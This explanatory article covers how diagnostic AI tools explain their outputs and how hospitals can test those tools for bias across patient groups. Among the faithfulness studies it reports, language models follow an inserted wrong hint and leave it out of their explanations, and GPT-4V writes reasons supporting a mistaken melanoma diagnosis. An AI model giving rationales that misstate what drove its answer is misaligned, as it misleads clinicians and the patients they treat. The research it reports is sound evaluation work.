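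The software finds similar cases by turning each image into an embedding, a long list of numbers that is similar for images the model treats alike. Xu and colleagues compared the new photograph's embedding with those of the training images and displayed three close matches that had the predicted diagnosis. Two came from patients with the same skin tone as the new patient and one from a patient with a different tone. Because the software shows only images with the predicted diagnosis, a reviewer checking a false prediction of melanoma sees three real melanomas but none of the harmless moles that may resemble the photograph even more closely.

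Feature scores suit tools that work from a list of findings such as age and blood results. The best-known method is SHAP, which borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. Anderson and Visweswaran (2025), in *The Effect of Enforcing Fairness on Reshaping Explanations in Machine Learning Models*, describe how each score measures the distance a finding moves one patient's prediction from the model's average:

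prediction = average prediction + sum of the feature scores

Suppose a model predicts an average risk of 10%. Given only a patient's age, it predicts 20%. Given only his calcium level, it predicts 16%, and given both, it predicts 40%. The credit for each finding depends on which one the model receives first, so SHAP averages that credit over the possible orders.

| Order | Credit to age | Credit to calcium |
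|---|---|---|
| Age first | +10 points | +20 points |
| Calcium first | +24 points | +6 points |
| Average (the feature score) | +17 points | +13 points |

The scores add up correctly (10 + 17 + 13 = 40), but they don't show that nearly half of the 30-point rise came from the combination of age and calcium, since age alone adds 10 points and calcium alone adds 6. They also describe the model, not the disease, so a score of +13 for calcium is no evidence that calcium matters that much in real patients. Seven findings can already be ordered in 5,040 ways. One of the datasets that Anderson and Visweswaran used has 210 features, and software can only approximate the scores for that many.

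Feature scores can reveal one kind of bias in a single case. If the model receives race as an input, the score for race shows how much it changed this patient's prediction. But if the model picks up the same information from a postcode or an insurance type, the score is assigned to that feature and race doesn't appear. Anderson and Visweswaran also found that retraining a model to narrow the racial gap in its errors can reorder its most important features, sometimes differently for Black patients and others. A clinician may therefore see unfamiliar reasons after a vendor has made a tool fairer. Familiar reasons don't guarantee that a tool works either, because software can rank a model's features whether or not the model is useful. One of Anderson and Visweswaran's retrained models, for urinary infections in small children, narrowed the gap only after its sensitivity had fallen from 53% to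 about 1%.

A language model can write out its reasoning before it answers, which researchers call a chain of thought, or it can be given an answer and write reasons for it. Xu and colleagues used the second method. Their image model chose the diagnosis, and they then gave the photograph and the diagnosis to GPT-4V, an early OpenAI model that accepts images, and told it to explain the diagnosis. GPT-4V had no access to the image model's workings. When the image model mistook a harmless but irregular mole for melanoma, GPT-4V gave reasons for melanoma, including that one half of the mole did not match the other.

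### Claims about the model and claims about the patient

A reviewer can make better use of any of these forms by separating claims about the patient from claims about the model's process. Suppose a language model gives the haematologist this rationale for her 61-year-old patient: "Myeloma is likely. Haemoglobin is 9.2 g/dL and calcium is 2.9 mmol/L. The calcium result weighed most heavily." The two blood results are claims about the patient, and she can look them up in the record. The last sentence is a claim about the model's process, which she cannot check in any record. If she asks the model whether it is true, she will only get more text of the same kind. *Explainability of Large Language Models* (2025) similarly concludes that people can hardly verify a language model's account of itself without outside sources.

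A heat map is only a claim about how the model reached its diagnosis. A line of feature scores also contains claims about the patient. The haematologist can check that the calcium was 2.9, but not that it added 13 points. She can judge by eye whether a retrieved image resembles her patient's, and a biopsy report may confirm the diagnosis attached to the retrieved image, but she cannot tell whether the model relied on the resemblance. Claims are hardest to separate in a written rationale, because "the raised calcium points to myeloma" can be a statement about medicine, the patient or the model.

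True statements about the patient can still support a wrong diagnosis if the explanation leaves out evidence against it. Xu and colleagues found that GPT-4V rarely invented clinical signs but often cited signs that were ambiguous or only partly present. A reviewer who confirms every sign in such an explanation has still not looked for evidence against the diagnosis.

### Whether written rationales reflect what drove the answer

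Researchers call an explanation faithful if it accurately reflects what produced the output. A reviewer can test this by changing the input and seeing whether the answer and the rationale change as they should, but not by reading the rationale alone.

*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested three models that have since been superseded, ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini Pro 2.5, on 100 multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. In one experiment, the models had to support each step of their reasoning with an exact quotation from the question. The researchers then blacked out one quoted passage at a time and reran the question. The answer changed for only about 10% of the steps.

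The other 90% may still have mattered. If a patient has three findings that each point to the same disease, removing any one should leave the diagnosis unchanged, even if the model used all three. Afolabi and colleagues accept that removing one step at a time gives only a lower limit on how many steps mattered. They also report that removing a step corrected wrong answers at a higher rate than it made right answers wrong, and take this as a sign of unfaithfulness. But the models initially got only 8 to 14 of the 100 questions wrong, so the higher rate applies to very few questions, and overall accuracy still fell by one to five percentage points.

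Their experiment with hints is harder to explain away. The researchers added a line to the question stating that a wrong option was correct. The models chose that option in 74% to 85% of cases, and their accuracy fell by 65 to 74 points. Claude mentioned the hint in about half of its explanations, while ChatGPT and Gemini almost never did. The researchers knew that the hint had driven most of the answers, yet many explanations left it out. Hospital notes contain hints too, such as a referral letter that suggests a diagnosis. A model might adopt the suggestion and write a rationale that reads like an independent opinion, though the experiment tested only blunt hints in exam questions.

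*Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, 2026), by an Eindhoven team separate from the dermatology researchers, reports a larger test of 14 models. The team changed clinical details in exam questions, for example from "acute" to "chronic". In 72.9% of these edits, the rationale did not mention the new detail and the answer stayed the same. When a question was changed to ask which drug prevents chronic mountain sickness, one small model still reasoned about the acute form. Accuracy stayed about the same when the team corrupted the rationale partway through or asked for no rationale.

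The unchanged answers are weak evidence by themselves, because two clinicians reviewed 197 of the edited questions and found the original answer still defensible in 98.5% of them. The rationales are stronger evidence, because they often omitted a change that a doctor would want acknowledged. But the 72.9% figure comes mainly from small open models, and individual figures ranged from 26% to 96%. The Eindhoven team had no reasoning text from the commercial models and could study only their answers.

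A correct answer does not show that the model's stated reasons produced it. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) reports that correct clinical answers often came with less faithful rationales than incorrect ones. This may be partly because easy questions contain several clues that are each enough to answer them, so no single clue matters much to the answer. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) identifies faithfulness as the clearest gap in how researchers evaluate these models. Until that gap closes, a reviewer is safest treating a written rationale as a list of things to check in the patient.

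### Lay people, students and physicians

An explanation's faithfulness to the model may not determine whether it helps people catch errors or misleads them. The dermatology trial by Xu and colleagues, published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, tested how explanations affect the people who read them. It included 623 lay people, 153 primary care physicians and 320 medical students. Each participant saw the model's prediction and confidence, either alone or with a heat map, similar cases or a written rationale. Some judged each image before seeing the model's output, and others saw the output first.

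The lay people looked at 12 photographs and decided whether each mole was melanoma or harmless. The researchers chose the images so that the tool was right on ten and wrong on two. The physicians and students had the harder task of naming up to three possible diagnoses for each of 12 photographs of skin disease. On that task, the tool was right about 79% of the time. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, when participants used the tool.

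| | Bare prediction | Heat map | Similar cases | Written rationale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lay people, all images | +4.8 | +5.5 | +6.3 | +7.7 |
| Lay people, tool right | +8.6 | +9.5 | +10.9 | +13.4 |
| Lay people, tool wrong | −14.6 | −15.3 | −17.0 | −21.1 |
| Physicians, first diagnosis | +25.8 | +21.6 | +21.0 | +17.7 |

Written rationales gave lay people the largest overall gain in accuracy, but only because the tool was right in five cases out of six. The rationales made people more likely to agree with the tool whether it was right or wrong. On these figures, a tool with written rationales improves lay accuracy only if it is right in more than about 61% of cases, assuming that people respond the same way to a weaker tool. A tool that exceeds that level on average may still fall below it for one group of patients, and users would then judge those patients less accurately with the tool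 than without it.

For physicians, by contrast, wrong outputs changed accuracy by no more than about two points, whatever the display. Physicians gained most from the prediction alone and least from the written rationale, though the difference of 8.1 points was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval, 20.7 points worse to 4.4 points better with the rationale). In Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, an MIT news report, the study's lead author, Orson Xu, suggests that a clinician already has a diagnosis in mind and checks the tool against it, while a lay person uses the explanation to form an opinion.

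That may be right, but the physicians had little accuracy to lose. Without the tool, their first diagnosis was correct in only 11.5% of cases, so a wrong output could seldom replace a right answer. Jabbour's clinicians started at 73% accuracy and lost 11 points when shown biased predictions. The medical students are a better comparison because they did the same task as the physicians, and they relied on the tool more, whether it was right or wrong. But the measure of reliance is debatable. Xu and colleagues called participants deferential if they were right only when the tool was right. A physician with 11.5% accuracy has a 78% chance of missing two cases in a row even without the tool (0.885 squared), and so could be counted as deferential without having deferred to it.

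The finding about order uses the same measure. The share of deferential physicians was 19 percentage points higher when they saw the tool's output with a written rationale first than when they judged first. After the researchers controlled for other differences, the gap was about 12 points and no longer statistically significant (p = 0.150). Final accuracy was about the same in either order. The trial gives some reason to worry about showing a rationale first, but it doesn't establish that doing so increases deference.

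Physicians' confidence tracked their accuracy better with a written rationale (a correlation of 0.49) than without the tool (0.08). A doctor who knows when she is likely to be wrong can ask for a second opinion, even if the rationale has not improved her own diagnosis.

### Skin tone in the same trial

Xu and colleagues trained their models to perform evenly on light and dark skin. Lay people were 3.3 points more accurate on light skin without the tool and 1.7 points more accurate with it. For physicians, the gap was 4.6 points without the tool and 2.9 with it. Xu and colleagues conclude that the tool reduced the disparity.

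The evidence that the gap shrank is weak. A direct test of the change gave p = 0.356 for lay people and p = 0.641 for physicians, so chance could easily have produced either result. The lay people's gap was statistically significant before they used the tool and not afterwards, but that does not make the change significant. The researchers also selected the images so that participants would see an accurate and balanced tool. In testing, the underlying model averaged about 48% accuracy on the four main diseases in the physicians' task (49% on light skin and 43% on dark skin).

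Accuracy may explain why a tool widened the gap among primary care physicians in Groh's earlier skin study. Xu and colleagues point out that the gap in that study grew with a version that was 47% accurate and shrank with one that was 84% accurate. If accuracy is the reason, a hospital that installs a mediocre tool cannot count on an even-handed design to protect its darker-skinned patients. Neither trial tested whether any form of explanation helps physicians notice that a tool works less well for one group.

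### The wider evidence from medical imaging

Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. Of the studies that measured each outcome directly, 73% reported more trust and 68% reported better decisions. But the typical study had only about ten clinicians, and the review team judged 60% of the studies to be at high risk of bias from flawed methods.

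Some of the apparent benefit of an explanation comes from the prediction it accompanies. In one of the better studies, 35 neurosurgeons diagnosed brain scans with 82.5% accuracy alone, 87.7% with an AI prediction, and 88.5% with a prediction and a heat map. Comparing only the first and last figures shows a gain of six points, but the heat map accounts for less than one of them, and that difference was not significant. In one emergency department, 45 physicians used a tool with heat maps on real patients and did not change their diagnoses at all.

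Only six of the 51 studies directly tested whether explanations stop clinicians from accepting wrong outputs. Two found a benefit, two found harm, one found no effect and one had mixed results. In one of the studies that found harm, clinicians accepted 86% of the wrong outputs. Both designs that helped deliberately made agreement harder, for instance by presenting contrasting explanations. Ud Din and colleagues warn that standard explanations may encourage automation bias, and that increasing trust may not improve safety. Trust is also a poor measure for a hospital to adopt, because a reviewer needs to trust the tool less when it is wrong.

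### What a tool should give its reviewer

A tool can make review easier even if nobody can follow its reasoning. It is most useful when it supplies evidence that the clinician can check, with the details needed to find it, such as the date of a blood test or the position of a cell on the slide. The evidence should include findings that count against the diagnosis. Xu and colleagues suggest showing conflicting features or similar cases when the clinician's first diagnosis differs from the tool's, and keeping the rationale short in routine cases.

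The tool should also show its uncertainty. In Gitau's example, the split of 52% to 48% would show a reviewer that the borderline cell deserves a second look, but the label "plasma cell" alone would not. A percentage is only useful if it is calibrated, which means, for example, that about 90% of outputs marked 90% are right. A clinician cannot check this from one case, and the hospital must check it separately for each group. In the invented hospital, outputs marked 90% could be right 92% of the time in group A and 82% in group B. Because group A is four times as large, the average across both groups would be exactly 90%.

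The screen should show missing information on its own line. A blank calcium field might mean that nobody measured calcium, and software that fills the blank with a typical value makes an untested patient look healthy. If a particular test would decide between two diagnoses, as the vitamin C test did in the scurvy case, the tool should name that test.

An AI tool should refuse some inputs. A tool tested only on adults should not score a child's X-ray, and a cell counter should reject a blurred slide. The tool must give its reason for refusing, because Jabbour's later study suggests that some clinicians read a withheld prediction as a sign that the disease was absent. The hospital should also count refusals by group. If poor images or incomplete records are more common in group B, those patients will lose the tool's help more often.

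None of this would show the clinician that a tool is biased, but a vendor or hospital that has measured the bias can tell her. Hatherley and colleagues recommend giving users what Mark Theunissen and Jacob Browning call institutional explanations, which cover how a company designed and tested a tool and what it did to avoid bias. The hospital can add the tool's reliability and known weaknesses. In the invented hospital, the most useful addition would be the error rate for patients like the one on the screen. Among patients the tool does not flag, 1.2% of group A (80 of 6,560) and 3.0% of group B (50 of 1,670) have the disease. A clinician who sees the 3.0% rate for a group B patient might order a further test that she would not order at 1.2%.

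### The dispute over whether explanations are needed

Some philosophers and computer scientists think it is irresponsible to act on an opaque model without an explanation. Hatherley and colleagues set out two arguments for this view, besides the one about discrimination, which they take from Maya Krishnan. The first is that a clinician is not justified in accepting an output if she cannot understand the reasoning behind it. The second is that she has no rational way to choose between her own judgment and the tool's output when they differ. Rudin also rejects post hoc explanations. She argues that an explanation that matched the model completely would be the model, so nobody would need the original, and that an explanation that doesn't match it completely must be wrong somewhere. On this view, hospitals should use models that people can follow from the start.

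Others think that proven accuracy is enough. In *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) want experts to test and certify how well a system performs instead of explaining its outputs afterwards. They distinguish trust, a psychological confidence that may come from a sense of understanding, from reliance, which rests on consistent performance that others can verify. Doctors have relied on treatments in this way before. For example, they prescribed lithium for decades because of trial results, without knowing how it worked. Afroogh and colleagues still see a place for explanation methods in debugging, and for research on how models work inside.

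Hatherley and colleagues defend post hoc explanations against both camps. They note that we rely on human experts' explanations even though experts often cannot accurately describe how they reached their judgments, and that simplified scientific models help people understand despite being literally false. They cite a study by Julian Senoner and colleagues in which radiologists' accuracy in finding lung lesions was 4.7 percentage points higher with heat maps than with the prediction alone, because they more often followed correct predictions and overruled wrong ones. They also cite Xinru Wang and Ming Yin, who found that explanations helped users predict how a model's output would change with its input. Hatherley and colleagues do not claim that explanations are enough, and they recommend combining them with information about reliability and with procedures that slow the user down.

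The argument about justification seems too strong. The doctor in the scurvy case had good reason to accept the diagnosis once the vitamin C result came back, whatever had produced it. The argument about disagreement is more convincing. A track record can show that the tool is usually right when it and the doctor disagree, but it can't identify the exceptions. Something about the particular patient might reveal one, such as a scan that belongs to somebody else. This is a reason to want checkable evidence, but a clinician can use such evidence without knowing how the model works.

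Rudin's dilemma also proves less than it seems to, because an explanation can be incomplete without being false, just as a street map can be accurate about the part it covers. The comparison with human experts is limited because a doctor can ask a colleague what he saw, and often knows from years of working together when to doubt him. The appeal to proven accuracy depends on how that accuracy was proven. The invented hospital's tool would have passed certification based on average accuracy, or on a reference standard with the same blind spots.

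A trial could settle much of the disagreement if it included a fake explanation. One group of clinicians would receive a bare prediction with the tool's error rates for each patient group. A second would also receive a real explanation, and a third a plausible explanation taken from an untrained model. A fourth would use a transparent model of equal accuracy. Some of the tool's errors would be random, and others would affect one group of patients. The researchers would count the errors clinicians rejected and the correct outputs they kept. If clinicians did better with the real explanation than with the fake one or the bare prediction, that would support Hatherley and colleagues. If they did as well with error rates alone, that would support Afroogh and colleagues, and if they did better with the transparent model, that would support Rudin. The dermatology trial had a bare-prediction group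 but no fake explanation, and its tool was designed to perform evenly across patient groups.

No trial would settle the moral question of whether patients are owed the reasons for a diagnosis even if hearing them makes no difference to its accuracy. If so, a clinician can meet part of that duty by explaining the evidence in the patient's record, but she would have to add that she does not know whether the tool relied on it.

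## Testing the tool on local patients before use, group by group

A hospital that wants to tell its clinicians how often a tool fails in each patient group usually has to measure this itself, because developers rarely publish it. Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, read the public summaries of 691 AI devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared by July 2023. Only 60 summaries reported performance for any subgroup, and only 17 reported it by race or ethnicity. Among the summaries that gave the number of people tested, the median was 300. If one in ten people had the disease, a test of that size would include only 30 patients with the disease across all groups.

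Newer devices are only slightly better documented. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) found that the summaries for 26 of the 168 devices authorised in 2024 (15.5%) gave the race or ethnicity of the people tested, up from 3.6% in an earlier review. Listing who took part does not show how well the tool worked for each group, and only 49 of the 168 summaries gave both sensitivity and specificity even for all participants combined.

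Published studies rarely report how well a tool performs in each demographic group. Walston, Takita and colleagues (2026) examined 545 studies of 252 radiology products in *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI*. Only 77 studies gave both the size of each demographic group and the tool's performance in it, and only eight did so for race or ethnicity. In Japan, *Scoping review of regulatory transparency in AI-based radiology software* found no approved product with performance reported by age, sex or ethnicity.

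This silence is no reason to assume the tools work equally well for everyone. Almarie and colleagues cite a review in which 9 of 11 studies of AI in cardiology found significant differences between racial or ethnic groups. *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in the Diagnostic Performance of AI Systems* reports such differences for several imaging tools.

The hospital therefore needs its own group test. Before the test starts, it should write down the groups, the measure, the reference standard and the largest gap between groups it will accept. A hospital that has already seen the results, and perhaps paid for the tool, can easily find a grouping or a limit under which the tool passes. The hospital then runs the tool on local patients without showing anyone the output, and counts the errors in each group.

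### Choosing the groups

Most tests start with sex, age and race. Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026) argue in *KAISEN*, a method for auditing clinical risk models, that testing only by race and sex misses gaps linked to insurance, income, education and housing. Tests should also compare results by equipment. The Japanese review mentions a lung nodule detector with a sensitivity of 65% on one maker's scanners and 69% on another's. If most group B patients attend a clinic with the less suitable scanner, the difference in equipment leads to a difference in sensitivity between groups.

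A language model can help draft the list. Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Ablation Study of a Fairness Auditing Agentic System for Bias Mitigation*, gave open models a library of 39 articles on bowel cancer in people under 50 and asked which patients were at a disadvantage. The models' answers were closer to a statement approved by specialists when they had the library than when they did not. But the researchers measured only how similar the answers were in meaning to that statement, which does not show that the advice was correct. Someone who knows the disease and the local patients should therefore check the draft.

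Bias may be worst where categories overlap, for example among older women in group B, but each further split leaves fewer patients in each group. In *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026), 75% of groups defined by one characteristic were large enough for a reliable test, compared with 31% of groups defined by two and none of those defined by three. The largest estimated effect had substantial uncertainty. A hospital that sees a large gap in a small group should collect more cases before dismissing the gap as chance.

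Testing many groups also produces false findings. If a tool works equally well in every group and the hospital makes 20 independent comparisons at the usual 5% significance level, it has a 64% chance of finding at least one "significant" gap. The Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of comparisons, limits this risk but requires more patients. It is more practical to choose a few groups in advance whose results will decide whether the hospital uses the tool, and to treat a gap in any other group as something to investigate further.

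### Choosing the measure

A model can be less accurate for one group of patients yet find more of the disease in that group. Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, tested a model that looks for enlarged hearts on chest X-rays. Its overall accuracy was 87%, but it found only 47% of the enlarged hearts. It was less accurate for Black patients than for White patients (83% against 87%), but it found a larger share of their enlarged hearts (60% against 43%). Its accuracy was lower for Black patients because it gave them more false alarms and more of them had the disease. A reviewer who compared only accuracy would conclude that the model served Black patients worse, and would overlook the White patients whose enlarged hearts it missed.

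Overall sensitivity can hide just as much. Walston and colleagues give a formula for the worst case, which assumes here that the disease is equally common in every group:

lowest possible sensitivity in a group = 1 − (1 − overall sensitivity) / group's share of patients

A tool with an overall sensitivity of 84% could have a sensitivity of only 66% in women if women are 47% of the patients. In the invented hospital, overall sensitivity is 87% and group B makes up a fifth of the patients. If all 130 missed cases were in group B, the tool's sensitivity in that group would be 35%.

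The harm each error does should determine which error rate to compare between groups. Roy and colleagues apply this to several hospital tools. For a sepsis alarm, they compare missed cases at a fixed rate of alarms, because each hour's delay in treating septic shock lowers the chance of survival. With a tool that predicts death in hospital, a false alarm can also do serious harm, because it may lead doctors to discuss ending treatment with the family of a patient who would have survived. Ionescu and colleagues recommend comparing missed cases of early bowel cancer, because Black and Hispanic patients already tend to be diagnosed late.

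Researchers call equal sensitivity across groups "equal opportunity". "Equalised odds" also requires equal specificity, and "demographic parity" means that the tool flags the same share of each group. Other researchers want patients with the same flag or score to be equally likely to have the disease, whichever group they belong to.

These aims conflict when the disease is more common in one group. Suppose a tool has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity in both groups, but the disease is twice as common in group B as in group A.

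| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| With the disease | 10% | 20% |
| Flagged | 18% | 26% |
| Flagged patients who have the disease | 50% | 69% |

The tool has the same error rates in both groups, but it flags more patients in group B, and those flags are more likely to be correct. To make flags equally reliable in both groups, the developer would have to make the error rates unequal, unless the tool made no mistakes. In the invented hospital, the disease is equally common in both groups, so equal error rates would also make the flag rates and the reliability of flags equal.

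In 48 runs on simulated patients, Roy and colleagues recalibrated the risk scores separately for each group. The scores became more trustworthy as probabilities, but the gap in error rates between groups narrowed in only 19 runs. When they instead set a separate threshold for each group, the gap narrowed in all 48. In Physics World's *AI algorithms in radiology*, specialists doubt that a universal measure of fairness will ever exist. They want vendors to document the thresholds their tools use, because moving a threshold can change which group fares worse.

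The invented hospital should compare sensitivity across groups first, because a missed case is worse for it than a false alarm. It must still check specificity, because a tool that flags every patient has a sensitivity of 100% in every group.

### Fixing the reference standard

The hospital cannot calculate sensitivity until it has decided who has the disease. *High Time for Pathology AI* lists three ways to settle this: agreement among several experts, extra laboratory tests, and the patient's later outcome. Expert agreement is usually the quickest, but the experts may all make the same mistakes about group B. Extra tests and later outcomes depend less on their judgement, though waiting for outcomes can add months.

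The choice of reference standard can change a test's conclusion. Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026), in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, asked 51 high-school students to judge 50 knee X-rays for osteoarthritis, with and without a deliberately imperfect AI tool. Measured against the labels in a public database, the students' accuracy rose from 60.4% to 65.3% with the tool. A panel of one radiologist and two trainees then graded the same images without seeing the labels or the tool's output, and judged 23 of the 50 indeterminate. On the other 27, accuracy rose only from 78.4% to 80.8%, which was not significant in the main analysis.

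Most of the apparent benefit came from the 23 images that the panel could not classify. When the researchers counted all of these as healthy, or all as diseased, the tool again gave no significant benefit. The panel members often disagreed before they conferred, so their labels were not necessarily better, but the study shows that two sets of expert labels can lead to different conclusions about the same answers. A hospital should therefore keep "uncertain" as a category in its reference standard, count the uncertain cases in each group, and check whether its conclusion changes with how it classifies them.

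AI suggestions can also contaminate a reference standard. Baltay and colleagues did not test this, but their students recorded one answer before they saw the tool's output and another afterwards. According to the original labels, 184 wrong answers became right and 59 right answers became wrong, so the students changed nearly one answer in ten. If the researchers had used the final answers as a reference standard, they would have judged the tool partly against answers it had influenced. Clinicians may change their minds less often than students, but the same risk applies to them.

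At the invented hospital, the tool misses 50 of the 200 diseased patients in group B each year. Suppose the doctors who make the reference diagnoses see the tool's output and wrongly accept its "no disease" result for 20 of those 50. The record then contains only 180 diseased patients, of whom the tool flagged 150, so its measured sensitivity rises from 75% to 83% although the tool has not improved. To prevent this, these doctors must not see the output. The hospital should also ask the developer whether AI helped to label the test cases.

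### Running the tool silently

In a silent trial, the tool runs on data from real patients as they arrive, but clinicians do not see its output and patients receive their usual care. Because clinicians do not know whom the tool has flagged, they do not order extra tests for those patients alone. Such tests would make disease easier to find among flagged patients than among the rest.

Kwong, Erdman and colleagues (2022), in *The silent trial*, describe a silent trial at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto. Their model used ultrasound images to predict which infants with a swollen kidney would need surgery for a blockage. They measured its performance by AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen diseased case above a randomly chosen healthy one. The AUROC fell from 0.90 in the original tests to 0.50 in the silent trial, which is no better than chance.

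The model had flagged every kidney, so its sensitivity was 100% and its specificity was zero. The team first suspected that the new patients' ages, or which kidney was affected, had caused the failure, but adjusting for these barely helped. Most of the failure came from the file format. The model had been trained on JPEG images, and the new ones were PNGs. When the team converted them to JPEGs, the AUROC rose to about 0.85. After the team retrained the model, its AUROC reached 0.91 in a second silent trial with new patients. A clinician reviewing a single case would probably not have suspected the file format.

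Many silent trials check less than this one did. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 silent trials but no formal guidelines for running them. Most of the trials reported technical measures such as AUROC, and far fewer compared the outputs with diagnoses verified at the hospital. An international project called CANAIRI is now writing guidance, according to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine*.

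A silent trial also lets a hospital estimate how many alerts its staff would receive, as *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* points out. The trial cannot show how clinicians will respond to those alerts. In Groh's skin study, a tool that performed similarly on light and dark skin still widened the gap in primary care physicians' diagnostic accuracy between the two.

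### How long the run must last

A hospital that stops too early may miss a large gap. The usual calculation allows a 5% chance of finding a gap when none exists, and an 80% chance, called the power, of finding a gap of the stated size. If the tool's sensitivity is *p* in one group and *q* in the other, the number of diseased patients the hospital needs from each group is roughly:

diseased patients per group = 7.85 × [*p*(1 − *p*) + *q*(1 − *q*)] / (*p* − *q*)²

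The constant 7.85 comes from the chosen significance level and power. For sensitivities of 90% and 75%, the calculation is 7.85 × (0.09 + 0.1875) / 0.0225, or about 97 patients with the disease. One patient in ten has the disease, so the hospital must run the tool on about 970 patients from group B. It sees 2,000 patients from that group a year.

| Sensitivity in groups A and B | Diseased patients per group | Group B patients | Length of run |
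|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 75% | about 97 | about 970 | 6 months |
| 90% and 85% | about 680 | about 6,800 | nearly 3½ years |

A gap one third as large requires seven times as many patients, mainly because the formula divides by the square of the gap. The hospital can shorten both runs by counting all its group A patients instead of matching the numbers in group B. With four times as many patients from group A, it needs about 74 diseased patients from group B to detect the larger gap, which takes four and a half months, and about 470 to detect the smaller one, which takes a little over two years. If it makes five comparisons and applies the Bonferroni correction, the 97 in the table becomes about 144.

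Real silent trials are often too small for this. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes a six-month silent trial in which researchers at Great Ormond Street Hospital in London used a model to predict length of stay for 1,052 admissions. If those patients had been like the invented hospital's, about 210 would have come from group B, and 21 of those would have had the disease.

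Walston and colleagues instead calculate how many patients are needed to estimate a tuberculosis tool's sensitivity to within five percentage points for each sex. At a sensitivity of 90%, that takes 139 patients with tuberculosis of each sex. If a tenth of the patients have tuberculosis, the study needs about 1,400 men and 1,400 women. They suspect that 14 of the 21 published tuberculosis datasets they examined are too small.

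### Reading the result and deciding whether to block the tool

The result for each group needs a confidence interval, the range of true values that fit the counts reasonably well. If the invented tool performs in a six-month run exactly as its true error rates predict, the hospital will obtain these figures:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| With the disease | 400 | 100 |
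| Flagged among them | 360 | 75 |
| Sensitivity (95% confidence interval) | 90% (87% to 93%) | 75% (66% to 82%) |
| Specificity (95% confidence interval) | 90% (89% to 91%) | 90% (88% to 92%) |

These are Wilson intervals, which remain sensible when numbers are small or a rate is close to 100%. In the second Toronto trial, Kwong and colleagues reported a sensitivity of 100% in girls, with an interval from 100% to 100%, but the data included only six obstructed kidneys in girls. A Wilson interval for six out of six runs from 61% to 100%, so the result is weak evidence of whether the model works as well for girls as for boys.

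The gap in sensitivity at the invented hospital is 15 points, with an interval from 6 to 24. The board should convert the gap into missed cases to decide how large a gap is tolerable. Group B has 200 diseased patients a year, so each five points means ten more missed cases a year. The board might accept five points for a slow disease that doctors will probably find at the next visit, and much less for one that kills within days.

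If the hospital blocks a tool only when the gap between groups is statistically significant, a developer can pass by testing very few patients. Approving a tool only when the whole confidence interval for the gap lies below the limit is safer. The invented tool fails this rule under any limit below 24 points, but the rule can also fail a good tool. For example, a tool with 90% sensitivity in both groups has about an 85% chance of passing after six months if the limit is ten points, but only about a one in three chance if the limit is five. A board that wants the stricter limit therefore needs a longer test. It should also set a minimum sensitivity, because a tool that misses half the cases in both groups has no gap.

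Roy and colleagues warn that a test may find no gap for at least three reasons: there is no gap, the test checked the wrong features, or the group was too small. The report to the board should therefore state the smallest gap the test could reliably have found, which is about 12 points after six months at the invented hospital.

If the tool fails, the hospital can reject it or ask the developer to retrain it. The hospital can also lower the threshold for flagging patients in group B, which would catch more cases in that group but also cause more false alarms. Any changed version needs another silent run on new patients, because a threshold chosen to fit one set of patients will perform better on those patients than on others.

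### What a small hospital can do

A hospital with a tenth of the invented hospital's patients would need about five years to detect even the 15-point gap, with equal numbers from each group. It can get an answer sooner by pooling results with other hospitals. For children's imaging, where patients are few, AuntMinnieEurope's *Review highlights opportunities and risks of AI in pediatric imaging* lists shared registries and federated learning, in which hospitals train a model together without exchanging patient records. A group test requires even less sharing, because each hospital can send just four totals for each group: diseased patients flagged and missed, and healthy patients flagged and unflagged. Five hospitals the size of the invented one could detect the five-point gap in about eight months. They should compare the groups within each hospital before combining the results, since a tool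 may fail at one site because of its scanners or file formats.

A hospital can also measure sensitivity on stored cases, because sensitivity depends only on patients who have the disease. It can run the tool on the scans of everyone in group B whom it diagnosed in the past five years. This takes days instead of years, but it leaves out patients whom doctors never diagnosed. It also would not have revealed the file problem in Toronto if the stored images were in the old format. A short silent run on new patients can check for such faults, even if it is too small to measure a gap.

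The hospital can also make the purchase depend on the developer's data. It should ask for patient counts in each group, because "100% sensitivity in women" could be based on six patients. It should also ask for the threshold and how experts made the labels. The developer may have little data to offer. HealthDay's *Huge gap exists between regulatory authorization clinical validation of AI medical devices* (2026) reports that only 2.5% of 1,357 FDA-cleared AI devices had links to registered prospective trials. A hospital without a programmer may still be able to analyse the data it does get. *Fairboard* (Ruffle, Mohinta and colleagues, 2026) offers a free, no-code dashboard that compares a brain-imaging model's performance across groups.

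If none of this produces enough cases, the hospital can still tell clinicians that nobody has tested the tool adequately in group B. They then know not to treat an unflagged result in that group as good evidence that the patient is healthy.

### Finding groups that nobody recorded

A group test can compare only recorded groups. Bissoto and colleagues, at the University of Bern and elsewhere, tried to find unrecorded groups by having software sort the X-rays. Their dataset had 223,228 images, with unusually detailed records of the patients, their other illnesses and how staff took each image. They set aside 22,281 images for the final test.

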